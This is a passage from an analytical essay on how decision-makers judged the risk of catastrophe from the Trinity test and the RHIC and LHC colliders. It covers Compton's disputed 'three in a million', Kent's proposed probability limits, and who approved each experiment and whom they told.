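Only one decision-maker in the three cases is on record as naming the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly said he would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The only source for this is a 1959 magazine article, published 14 years after the Trinity test, and some later writers have misreported it.

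### Compton's "three in a million"

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Compton told her about Oppenheimer's warning that an atomic bomb might explode the air or the sea, and said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

In a paragraph that Inside Science quotes, Buck writes that Compton would not have proceeded if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She adds that the calculated figure was "slightly less", so the project continued. In her version, three in a million is the threshold for acceptable risk, and she does not give the exact calculated figure.

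Philip Ball's account in Nautilus also treats the figure as a threshold. Horgan instead gives it as a calculated result, "slightly less" than one in three million, and repeats this in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). One in three million is one-ninth of three in a million. Buck's own words show that "one in three million" is a mistake.

It is harder to know whether Compton really gave Buck the number. Ball points out that many of the quotations in her article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. But the number did not come from the memoir, in which Compton describes a stricter standard, that nobody should make the bombs without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

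Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure. Her article told the public that he was prepared to gamble with the whole human race, so if she had misunderstood him, he had good reason to say so and could easily have done it. Kent knows of no attempt by Compton to correct her. This argument from silence is fairly weak. Kent himself notes that the article caused no controversy, so perhaps nobody pressed Compton about it, and he died three years later.

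Bethe gave two different explanations for Compton's figure. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In April 2000, when Kent asked him through the physicist Kurt Gottfried, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and said it was "far, far too large". Bethe had also told Horgan in 1991 that Compton never saw the calculations and that the fear was still on Compton's mind when he gave the interview. Compton might well have remembered being reassured and, without having seen the details, invented a figure to convey how small the risk was.

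Compton may therefore have cited a limit of three in a million, but his remark is poor evidence that anyone applied such a limit in 1945. The Los Alamos physicists never calculated a probability, so they had no figure that could have been "slightly less" than that.

If Compton did mean it, the threshold was high. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more than 20,000 people on an average day, and someone who believed that the bomb would shorten the war by even a day might have accepted that risk. That reasoning gives no weight to future generations, and the risk also fell on countries that had no part in the war.

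### Bethe's answer that ignition was impossible

Horace Dudley brought the figure of slightly less than three in a million to a wider scientific audience in November 1975, when he cited it in his *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the danger of ignition. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but thought there were already many good reasons for it and no need to add a false one.

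Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, the Livermore laboratory's reply to Dudley, gives no probability of ignition either. The laboratory had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, assuming a nitrogen cross section at high energies five times the geometric size of the nuclei. The reactions died out after producing less than 2.5% of the energy the explosion had supplied. For the sea, the laboratory assumed a 500-megaton source and more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium. After the first burst of heat had faded, the fuel added only another 0.006%.

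Bethe had not always been so categorical. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the atmosphere or the sea. In his March 1946 article, he called the public's concern "very well taken". In a comment that Horgan published in 2023, the historian Alex Wellerstein said he suspected that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and was playing down how much worry there had been in 1945.

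Part of the change was justified because the evidence had improved. Wellerstein writes that in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the ignition calculation from first principles. The group improved the method and reached essentially the same conclusion. By the time Bethe answered Dudley in 1976, experimenters had also measured the nitrogen reactions that the wartime physicists had to guess, so "simply impossible" was a much better supported claim than it would have been in July 1945.

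If a catastrophe is impossible, nobody needs to decide what probability of it would be acceptable, but only people who can check the physics, or who trust those who did, can rely on that. Percy Bridgman, the Nobel laureate who protested before the 1946 naval tests, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak, which, taken literally, sets the threshold at zero. Bridgman was more worried about the reputation of science than about the oceans. He feared that if the public later learned that physicists had been careless with such a question, the reaction might end scientific freedom.

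### The "comfortable margin of error" at RHIC

The RHIC reviewers, Busza and colleagues, did not set a threshold, but in their first report, in October 1999, they commented on whether their safety margins were large enough. They calculated how many dangerous strangelets cosmic rays would have left on the Moon if such strangelets were common enough for RHIC to make one in ten years. Two of their sets of assumptions gave about 10,000 and 50,000. They wrote that these cases left "a comfortable margin of error", since the Moon still exists.

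These results put upper bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the risk. Kent remarked that no sane person would try to reassure the public by calling a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth comfortable, and he suspected that the reviewers had confused themselves.

In a note added in 2015, he guesses how. If cosmic rays should have left n dangerous strangelets on the Moon on average, the chance that they left none, and that the Moon survived, is e⁻ⁿ. Suppose first that RHIC was almost certain to cause a disaster. Then n would be 10,000 and the Moon's chance of survival would be

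e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

which is zero for all practical purposes, so the Moon's survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. Now suppose instead that the chance of a disaster at RHIC was 1 in 10,000. Then n falls to 1, and the Moon's chance of survival is

e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

If the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving, its survival is very weak evidence against a disaster. The argument rules out a disaster that was nearly certain, but it does little to rule out one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is far too high for the end of the world.

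The first report contains a similar slip about the supernova bound of Dar and colleagues. The reviewers described that bound as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". The bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the "required" value would be 2, and a collider that only just met it could be expected to make two dangerous strangelets in ten years. Dar and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is how long their upper bound would take to rise to certainty.

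After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases. They wrote in the 2000 version that they did not attempt to decide "what is an acceptable upper limit" on the probability, or to weigh the probability against the consequences, and they relied on theory instead. Kent accepts that this position may be defensible but says it is "not the case that was originally made". That is a little unfair, because the reviewers had already written in 1999 that theory alone would let them exclude any safety problem, though they had also offered the cosmic-ray evidence as "ample reassurance".

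CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 do not specify an acceptable probability either. Like Bethe, both groups of reviewers concluded there was no danger, so they had no risk to compare with a limit.

### How Kent derived his limits

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thought scientists should not be left to set these limits case by case, by their own standards. In 2003 he tried to work out a limit consistent with how society treats other dangers. He set aside the theoretical arguments against strangelets and considered only whether the astronomical bounds were reassuring.

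He starts from the rule that if the evidence shows only that a risk is no higher than some value, a decision-maker relying on that evidence alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that value. Under this rule, the decision-maker has to judge Dar and colleagues' main bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ as if it meant the full 120 expected deaths.

Most people ignore personal risks of this size. Kent notes that an average American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year is about as high. To show that the collider case is different, he relies on two principles from standard risk analysis:

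- People are normally averse to risk. A gamble is at least as bad as the certainty of its average cost, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit.
- The cost of deaths rises at least in proportion to their number, so losing N people is at least N times as bad as losing one.

Together these principles imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. Kent thinks the government would clearly never have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would accept fewer than ten deaths. Few people would want to defend a public policy that rejects the second principle and treats the deaths of the last billion people as mattering less than those of the first.

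For a risk to be negligible, rather than merely acceptable, the expected number of deaths must be far below one. With about six billion people alive, this gives Kent's first limit:

probability of catastrophe ≪ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The sign ≪ means "much less than". Both of Dar and colleagues' bounds fail this test, as do most of the lunar bounds. The strongest lunar bound, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, corresponds to about an eighth of an expected death, which Kent still does not consider clearly negligible.

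His second limit comes from British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board, which then advised the government on radiation, required the risk of serious harm from a waste site to stay below 10⁻⁵ a year. Operators had to keep looking for improvements until it was below 10⁻⁶. These figures applied to the people most at risk, usually between a few and a few hundred, and the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten. Kent reads this as a refusal to accept more than a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing about five people. The equivalent for everyone on Earth is

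10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Dar and colleagues' main bound, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or about two million times higher.

The most questionable step in Kent's derivation is his assumption that regulators would demand a lower probability if more people would die together. Regulators often do so for large industrial accidents, but the British waste policy he cites does not contain that principle. The policy limits the risk to the most exposed people, and a limit of that kind usually applies to each person, however many share the risk. Applied that way to the whole planet, it would permit a one-in-a-million chance every year of killing everybody.

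His third limit counts future generations. Kent supposes that about 10¹⁰ people are alive at any time, that each lives for 100 years, and that humanity lasts for the billion years or so that the Earth has left. The number of future lives is then

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷

which is 10⁷ times the number of people alive at once. Dividing the second limit by 10⁷ gives 10⁻²² a year. Kent calls the calculation crude and admits that it is controversial. The waste policy does require people in the future to have at least the protection that people have now, but it is about protecting people who will exist. It leaves open whether someone who is never born has lost anything. To test the reader's intuition, Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Those who answer no will not be persuaded by the third limit.

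The lowest strangelet bound and the bound on vacuum decay both satisfy the second limit if the arguments behind them are correct. But the chance of an error in either argument is far larger than 10⁻¹⁵, so a single safety argument cannot provide the confidence that the limit requires.

### Objections to Kent's limits

Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel and was one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the risk bound by the world's population. Kent cited the remark as a warning to anyone inclined to trust the risk expertise of scientists chosen to defend their institution's experiments. More charitably, de Rújula may have thought the true risk was zero and objected to treating a bound as an estimate. But he and his co-authors had published the bound as evidence that RHIC was safe, and if people can rely on it for reassurance, they can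 also multiply it by the population.

Another objection is that Kent counts the possible harm from a risk but ignores the benefits of taking it. He accepts this in part. The comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for benefits, because people who say that RHIC should not kill 120 people know that it would also have produced discoveries. The 10⁻¹⁵ limit is more vulnerable to the objection, because RHIC might have led to an unforeseen discovery that saved a great many lives, and even a small chance of that could be much larger than 10⁻¹⁵. There might equally be unforeseen harms. Kent adds that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, and that nobody had defended RHIC on those grounds.

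Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, treated the question as one of costs and benefits in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He put a money value on human extinction, multiplied it by a probability of disaster, and compared the result with what RHIC was worth. This approach has no fixed threshold. A project passes if

probability of catastrophe < net benefit ÷ cost of extinction

Posner used $600 trillion as a deliberately low estimate of the cost of extinction. At that value, Dar and colleagues' main bound corresponds to an expected loss of at most $12 million, and the weakest lunar bound, 1 in 100,000, to $6 billion. If RHIC's discoveries were worth, say, $1 billion more than the machine cost, that net benefit would exceed the first expected loss but not the second. Nobody knows what the discoveries were worth, and the choice of bound changes the expected loss by a factor of 500. The cost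 of extinction is just as uncertain. $600 trillion is only $100,000 for each person then alive, whereas American regulators valued a life at several million dollars. Using their figure would make the acceptable probability dozens of times lower, even before counting future generations.

Some of Kent's colleagues argued that his limits were impossibly strict and would stop many activities besides collider experiments. Kent replied that engineers already work to limits of one in a million for hazards that would kill a handful of people, so much lower limits for specific ways of destroying the world might be achievable. He thought that RHIC's bounds could have been much tighter if physicists had done more theoretical work and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments before running the machine at full power. He accepted that this might delay some experiments and rule out others. He was willing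 to reconsider a consistent policy if it proved unworkable, but he wanted to see specific examples first.

Others objected that people do not live only to avoid death. They climb mountains and take other risks for pleasure, so perhaps the species should be equally relaxed about very small risks. Kent called this arguable, but he knew of no other value as widely shared as the preservation of life. He did not mention that a climber mostly risks his own life, which weakens the comparison.

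The objection that came closest to influencing policy was that humanity already lives with larger risks. The probability of an asteroid 10 kilometres across hitting the Earth is about 10⁻⁸ a year, but such an impact might not kill everyone, so the annual risk of extinction from asteroids may be nearer 10⁻⁹. Under the "asteroid test" based on this objection, an experiment is acceptable if it adds less risk of extinction than asteroids do, or, in a stricter version, very much less. Kent reports that several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed using the test to justify the strangelet bounds, and he cites a Brookhaven memo of February 2000. Dar and colleagues' main bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, would narrowly fail the test. The weakest lunar bound would fail by a factor of 1,000, and the strongest would pass easily.

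Kent found the reasoning unpersuasive, although he knew thoughtful people who accepted it. An unavoidable natural danger does not normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. He also noted that asteroid impacts may be avoidable. That point became stronger in 2022, when NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

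### The proposed thresholds

The proposed limits on the probability of catastrophe range from three in a million to 10⁻²² a year, and Bridgman's objection would allow no risk. Some limits apply to a whole experiment and others to each year it runs.

| Highest acceptable probability | Who proposed it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the project | Compton, according to Buck, 1959 | None given; the bomb was a wartime project |
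| Zero, in effect | Bridgman, 1946 | No argument could justify even the slightest risk |
| None stated | Busza and colleagues, 1999 and 2000; CERN's reports, 2003 and 2008 | They argued that the disasters would not happen |
| 10⁻⁹ a year, or far less | People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven, around 2000 | The natural risk of extinction by an asteroid |
| Depends on the project | Posner, 2004 | Expected loss must be less than the net benefit |
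| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the LHC | Ord and colleagues, 2008, as an illustration | At most 1,000 expected deaths |
| Far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the experiment | Kent, 2003 | Expected deaths far below one |
| Far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year | Kent, 2003 | British policy on radioactive waste |
| Far below 10⁻²² a year | Kent, 2003 | The same policy, counting 10¹⁷ future lives |

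## Who made the decision, and whom they told

Most of the limits in that table came from people who had no power to stop a project. Those who had it relied on physicists who worked on the project or whom its managers had picked.

| | Trinity | RHIC | LHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the danger | Teller, inside the project | A magazine reader, Walter Wagner, and the physicist Frank Wilczek | Critics outside CERN, and physicists studying extra dimensions |
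| Who reviewed it | Bethe, Konopinski, Teller and colleagues | Four physicists chosen by Brookhaven's director; three theorists at CERN | CERN's safety groups of 2003 and 2008; its Scientific Policy Committee |
| Who could stop the experiment | The head of the Manhattan Project, the Secretary of War, the President | Brookhaven's director, the Department of Energy, Congress | CERN's director-general and Council |
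| Governments told of the danger | None on record | The United States; others could read the report | The 20 member states; others could read the reports |
| Foreign governments asked to consent | None | None known | Only CERN's members, through the Council |

### Oppenheimer's journey to Michigan

After Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the air, Oppenheimer telephoned Arthur Compton, who was on holiday at a lakeside house in Michigan. Oppenheimer thought the matter important enough to make the long train journey to see him. Compton drove him to the lake, where nobody could overhear them. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they agreed to continue the work while they found out how likely a bomb was to ignite the air or the sea.

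This meeting took place in 1942, though Philip Ball's account in Nautilus dates it to July 1943 and has Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos. Teller raised the question at Berkeley in July 1942, and in a 1991 interview cited by Inside Science, Bethe also dated Oppenheimer's alarm to that year. By July 1943, Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos and no longer worked under Compton, and Bethe had answered Teller a year earlier. Ball also writes that Roosevelt started the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in 1941, before either existed.

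In July 1942 the Army had only just joined the project, and it did not choose General Leslie Groves, the engineer who would run it, until September. So it was two physicists, meeting beside a lake, who decided to go on. They were not yet risking anything because the test was three years away, which left plenty of time to put the question to the government.

### What Roosevelt and Truman approved

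In *The President and the Atomic Bomb* (1988), Anders traced who had approved the Trinity test. Anders was a historian at the US Department of Energy. Officials there had repeatedly assured Congress that Roosevelt had approved the test, until someone pointed out that he had died before it took place. No single document shows who approved it. No law then required a president to approve a nuclear test, and Groves preferred to give instructions orally and had no secretariat to record decisions.

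On paper, a top policy group supervised the project. Its members were Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Roosevelt nominally headed the group but never took part. Over time Groves made more of the decisions himself and reported directly to Marshall and Stimson.

In August 1944 Groves reported to Marshall that testing the plutonium bomb before using it in combat would probably be desirable, because its design involved "many departures from known practices". According to Groves's notes, Roosevelt approved this report on 30 December, at a meeting that lasted a little over half an hour. Stimson and Groves had gone to see him because they believed that Britain had passed atomic information to France. They also talked about ore supplies, Soviet spying and plans for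 using the bomb. Anders thinks it unlikely that they discussed the test.

At the same meeting, Roosevelt approved a newer report that predicted the first plutonium bomb would explode with the force of only 500 tons of TNT. The Trinity explosion was about 50 times as large.

Truman knew almost nothing about the project when Roosevelt died. He met Stimson and Groves for 45 minutes on 25 April 1945, and they read a history of the project that gave early July as the date a plutonium bomb would be ready for testing. Truman asked questions and showed most interest in what the bomb meant for foreign relations. He did not object to the test, and Groves later described the president's role as "one of noninterference". Truman could have stopped the test, but his advisers presented it to him as one step in a plan that was well under way.

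None of the documents that Anders describes mentions ignition. This is only moderately good evidence that neither president knew of the possibility, because Anders was looking for approval of the test, not for warnings about it, and Groves left many conversations unrecorded.

### Ellsberg's claim about civilian leaders

Daniel Ellsberg, the former military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that there is no evidence the scientists ever told civilian leaders about the danger. He seems to be right about Roosevelt, Truman and Stimson. Two remarks from April 1945 come close to contradicting him. Truman wrote in his memoirs that James Byrnes, soon to be his Secretary of State, had told him of an explosive "great enough to destroy the whole world", but Byrnes was a lawyer and was probably exaggerating. Stimson warned in his memorandum for the meeting of 25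 April that modern civilisation might be completely destroyed, but he was writing about future wars.

The claim is too broad if it covers every civilian in authority, because Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the top policy group, knew of the risk. He wrote in his note about the Trinity test that people had once discussed the possibility of ignition and had joked about it a few minutes before the explosion. Groves, a soldier, knew too. According to Inside Science, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets before the test on whether it would destroy all life on Earth, and Groves wrote in his memoirs that this had annoyed him.

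So at least two of the project's leaders had heard of the danger and apparently never mentioned it to the President. They had a reasonable excuse, since the physicists had told them that ignition would not happen, and no president can hear about every hazard that experts have ruled out. Yet Teller admitted that October that the physicists' conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations at the time of the first test. Also, a president who has not heard of a risk cannot decide whether it is small enough to accept.

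Even the warnings that scientists wanted Truman to hear did not reach him. In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg describes a petition that the physicist Leo Szilard organised in 1945, which asked the government not to use the bomb without seriously considering the moral questions. A committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck reached similar conclusions. One of its members, Eugene Rabinowitch, proposed in writing that they tell the press and the public that the bomb was coming. Nothing came of it, and in 1971 he wrote that he still believed he would have been justified in telling them. Ellsberg's remark that "none of this got to Truman" refers to these scientists' efforts, which concerned bombed cities and an arms race, not ignition.

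### Britain and the Quebec Agreement

Britain had a say over the use of the bomb but not over the test. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each government promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without the other's consent. On 4 July 1945, the British government formally agreed to the bombing of Japan at a meeting of the committee that the two leaders had set up to run the partnership.

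The consent clause applied only to using the bomb against another country, so it did not cover the test in New Mexico, although an ignited atmosphere would have killed everyone in Britain too. The clause on information also barred each partner from warning a third government without the other's consent.

British scientists at Los Alamos were well placed to know about the question of atmospheric ignition. Rudolf Peierls led a group in Bethe's theoretical division, and James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, watched the test. It is unclear whether either reported the question to London, and there is no sign that the British government asked for a separate check. On 24 July, eight days after the test, Truman told Joseph Stalin about a new weapon of unusual power. Stalin already knew about the bomb from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British mission.

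### Speer on Heisenberg and Hitler

Some accounts contrast the Americans with Adolf Hitler, who supposedly refused to take the risk. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that Werner Heisenberg had explained atmospheric ignition to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who had then told Hitler. His interviewer concluded that Hitler had not wanted to risk burning the planet, whereas the American programme had been willing to.

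In his memoirs, Speer says he asked Heisenberg about runaway fission, not about nitrogen fusing in the air, and got no answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the Earth might become "a glowing star", and sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

Speer is also a poor witness. He was not a physicist, and he published his memoirs more than 25 years later, after 20 years in prison for war crimes. He had good reason to present himself as the sober man in Hitler's circle. By his own account, his minutes of meetings with Hitler mention nuclear fission only once. The entry, for 23 June 1942, records that he reported briefly on the subject and on the support he had given it, and does not mention any danger.

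The fear did not stop the German bomb. Nautilus explains that the German physicists doubted they could build one in time to affect the war, and the money went to the V-2 rocket instead. Speer's story shows at most that Hitler heard a garbled account of a planetary risk, though even that would be more than Roosevelt or Truman is known to have heard.

### Bridgman's protest

Percy Bridgman could object in 1946 because the US government had announced the naval tests at Bikini Atoll beforehand. He told Bethe that even the best human mind lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory". Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, forwarded the protest to Groves on 13 March, two days before Bethe's public explanation appeared.

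The protest may have encouraged the physicists to write up their calculations, but no known document shows this, and there is no evidence that it changed the tests. The Navy exploded two bombs at Bikini that July, one of them under water. The government had invited observers from other countries, including the Soviet Union, but had not asked those countries for consent. Even so, Bridgman and the public had received an argument they could check, which nobody outside the project had before Trinity.

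### Marburger's panel and the Department of Energy

The alarm about RHIC began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about the danger of black holes, along with a reply from Frank Wilczek. Wilczek dismissed black holes but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets. He also wrote that a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but newspapers reported the possibility anyway.

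Before the end of the month, John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists for a report. They were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, who had helped to start the fear they were assessing. Their first report is dated 28 September 1999.

Brookhaven belonged to the US Department of Energy, so the federal government had final authority. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of this first report, which included the mistaken remarks about comfortable margins. The reviewers withdrew those remarks in 2000. Kent thought the revision was scientifically adequate, but that Brookhaven should also have sought authorisation again and told the press. He knew of no attempt to do either. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

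Kent was describing only his understanding of the authorisation, and the department's own files might show a fuller review. The reviewers could reply that nothing important had changed, since they had always thought that theory alone was enough to show the collider was safe. But an official who had relied on the cosmic-ray figures would surely have wanted to know that their authors no longer called them reassuring. In his 2016 article, Johnson writes that the laboratory later upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

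Johnson attributes this partly to American law, which lets government agencies decide whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable. Agencies are much stricter with private companies. Those that regulate pollution, food and drugs often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, whereas the Department of Energy started RHIC when one set of assumptions gave an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of killing everyone. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the actual risk may be far below a loose upper bound. Still, a company would have had to satisfy an outside agency.

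There is no sign that Brookhaven or the US government consulted any foreign government about the danger. Japan's RIKEN institute was a partner in the collider, but that gave Japan no veto over it. The report was public, so other governments had several months to read it and object before collisions began, but none is known to have objected.

### How CERN decided

CERN's Council, on which each of the 20 member states had one vote, appointed the director-general and could have stopped the LHC. The member states had about 470 million inhabitants, or 7% of the world's population. Russia, Japan, India and the United States were observers without a vote, although the United States contributed $531 million to the LHC. China and every country in Africa and Latin America had neither a vote nor observer status.

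In 2007, questions from the press and the public led CERN's management to set up a new safety group of John Ellis and four other theorists. The group relied heavily on Giddings and Mangano's study of black holes. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the Council, received the study and the group's report in May 2008 and wrote its own assessment.

Johnson noticed that the wording became stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The safety group wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". The committee called the group's work a "proof" that excluded any possibility of danger. No stage added evidence that would justify the stronger wording.

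Johnson gets one detail wrong when he complains that the committee cited the survival of the Sun, an argument he says Giddings and Mangano never used. They used it for black holes that carry electric charge. But most of the Council's members were not physicists, and they would have read the strongest wording and been least able to check it. The Council could have asked whether a small remaining risk was acceptable, but its advisers had told it there was none.

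CERN published the study and the report only after the committee had approved them. Outsiders then had about twelve weeks to respond before the first beams circulated in September. Rainer Plaga wrote a detailed objection in seven weeks, and Giddings and Mangano answered part of it within 19 days. They did not address his point about lighter black holes.

Another critic, Otto Rössler, a German scientist known for his work on chaos theory, had calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth in little more than five years. CERN never formally answered him, but it arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a gravity expert at a Max Planck institute in Germany, to comment. Nicolai found Rössler's argument invalid and inconsistent. CERN posted his comments on a website about its environmental record, not on its safety pages.

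In August, Ellis told an audience at CERN about a poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. He said that getting the machine working would end the argument, and that within a few weeks everyone would know his group was right. A few weeks of operation could not have shown this, because by Giddings and Mangano's figures a stable black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

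### Whether the reviewers were independent

Johnson compares the LHC review to a drug company that asks five of its own employees whether a new drug is safe. The employees rely on a study that one of them wrote with a scientist who is about to take a visiting post at the company. The scientist represents Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. CERN had approved his application for a visiting position in 2006, and he held it in 2009. Even the 2003 group, which CERN described as independent, included one CERN scientist.

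RHIC's reviewers also had a stake. Busza led one of the collider's four experiments, and Sandweiss belonged to another. Johnson overstates the conflict when he writes that three of the four reviewers were experimental physicists who planned to work at the collider, since the other two, Jaffe and Wilczek, are theorists. The other group that cleared RHIC worked at CERN, which was planning its own heavy-ion collisions and would have faced the same objections.

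The Scientific Policy Committee was more independent than Johnson's comparison suggests. The five physicists who wrote its assessment, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, had their main posts outside CERN, but one, Peter Braun-Munzinger, was a leading member of ALICE, an LHC experiment. The American Physical Society's particle-physics division and Britain's Institute of Physics also endorsed the safety report. Neither depended on CERN, though many of their members hoped to use its results.

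Johnson suspects that Ellis was disingenuous when he told his audience that a few weeks of operation would settle the matter. He argues more broadly that a physicist with private doubts about the LHC had nothing to gain by voicing them. If the machine ran safely, the doubter would look foolish. If it destroyed the Earth, nobody would be left to admit that the doubter had been right. If the doubter's protest stopped the machine, nobody would learn whether it had been dangerous, and other physicists would blame the doubter for ending the most exciting experiment in a generation. A whistle-blower at a chemical plant can at least hope that events will prove the warning right.

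Physicists also had reason to fear for their laboratories. Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that most of the governments funding CERN were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". If he was right, the Council was unlikely to approve CERN's plans automatically, but a frank discussion of even a tiny risk could have done the laboratory serious harm. Francesco Calogero, an Italian theorist and former head of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, had seen a similar problem at RHIC. He wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had discussed its safety with seemed to care more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively. He thanked several people for their help without naming them.

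Expectations can distort even a calculation. Johnson cites a search for free quarks, which should carry a fraction of an electron's charge. The results agreed very well with the expected fractions. The researchers then repeated the analysis with a random number added to their data, removing the number only at the end, and the agreement disappeared.

The collider reviews contain too few known mistakes to show a bias of this kind. Kent found that both RHIC papers misinterpreted their own bounds, which made the collider look safer. But the numerical error in the RHIC reviewers' black-hole estimate made it look more dangerous.

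Johnson is less convincing when he argues that RHIC's reviewers revealed how much risk physicists will accept. He says they were "comfortable" with a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth, although Kent's corrected figure for the weakest bound is 1 in 10,000. More importantly, the reviewers believed there was no danger and had carelessly misunderstood what their bound allowed, so they had not agreed to take a risk of that size.

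### The physicists' reply

Defenders of the LHC sometimes asked why particle physicists, who loved their children and valued their own lives, would build a machine that could destroy the Earth. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects them of knowingly taking a large risk. Johnson replies that the dispute is about small probabilities, and that physicists might accept a higher one than other people would because they share the same danger but gain much more from the experiment. Sharing the danger also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because people who wrongly believe a machine is safe will switch it on even with their families nearby.

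Physicists also had reason to say that only specialists could judge the danger. Experts examined and rejected both Rössler's calculation and Plaga's main scenario. Johnson himself accepts that few people have both the training and the incentive to check a paper as long and technical as Giddings and Mangano's.

But a specialist need not have a stake in the experiment. Kent, a theoretical physicist who had no part in RHIC, found mistakes that its own reviewers had missed. Those mistakes were about what the bounds meant and how reassuring they were. Knowing about strange matter gave the physicists no special authority on how much risk other people should bear.

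Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to debate whether it met those limits. In 2000, Calogero proposed the red and blue teams that Ord and colleagues later recommended. CERN had eight years to adopt the idea before starting the LHC, but the group it set up in 2007 had no opposing team.

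## What courts and international law offered those who objected

In a lawsuit, each side normally calls its own experts, and a judge with no stake in the result decides between them. CERN's review had no such opposing team. Objectors to the two colliders went to court at least seven times, but there is no record of a judge hearing rival physicists argue about the danger.

| Case | What the objector wanted | How it ended |
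|---|---|---|
| Federal court, California, 1999 | To stop RHIC | No known ruling on safety; RHIC started in 2000 |
| Federal court, New York, 2000 | To stop RHIC | Dismissed on 26 May 2000 |
| District court, Zurich, 2008 | To restrain CERN | CERN had immunity |
| Federal court, Hawaii, 2008 | To halt the LHC | No jurisdiction, because American involvement was too small |
| Appeal from Hawaii, 2010 | To revive the case | No standing to sue |
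| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | An emergency order against the LHC | Refused without reasons |
| German courts, 2008 to 2010 | To make Germany press CERN for lower energies | No coherent account of the danger |
| German administrative court, 2012 | Protection from the LHC | The court accepted CERN's safety reports |

### RHIC and the gap in American law

On 14 May 1999, two months before *Scientific American* printed his letter, Walter Wagner sued to stop RHIC. According to Johnson's 2016 article, a retired astronomer, H. Kimball Hansen, supported him with an affidavit that called Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's use of supernovae "wholly faulty". Wagner filed a second suit, in New York, in March 2000, and the court dismissed it a few weeks before the first collisions. Accounts of the New York suit give the dismissal date but not the judge's reasons.

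American law gave Wagner little to work with in any case. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, people can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to let them. Johnson looked for a law that would let a court review a dangerous experiment run by a government agency, and found several near misses:

- The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim compensation for harm that federal employees cause. It does not let a court stop the activity beforehand, and it exempts decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, such as how much experimental risk to accept.
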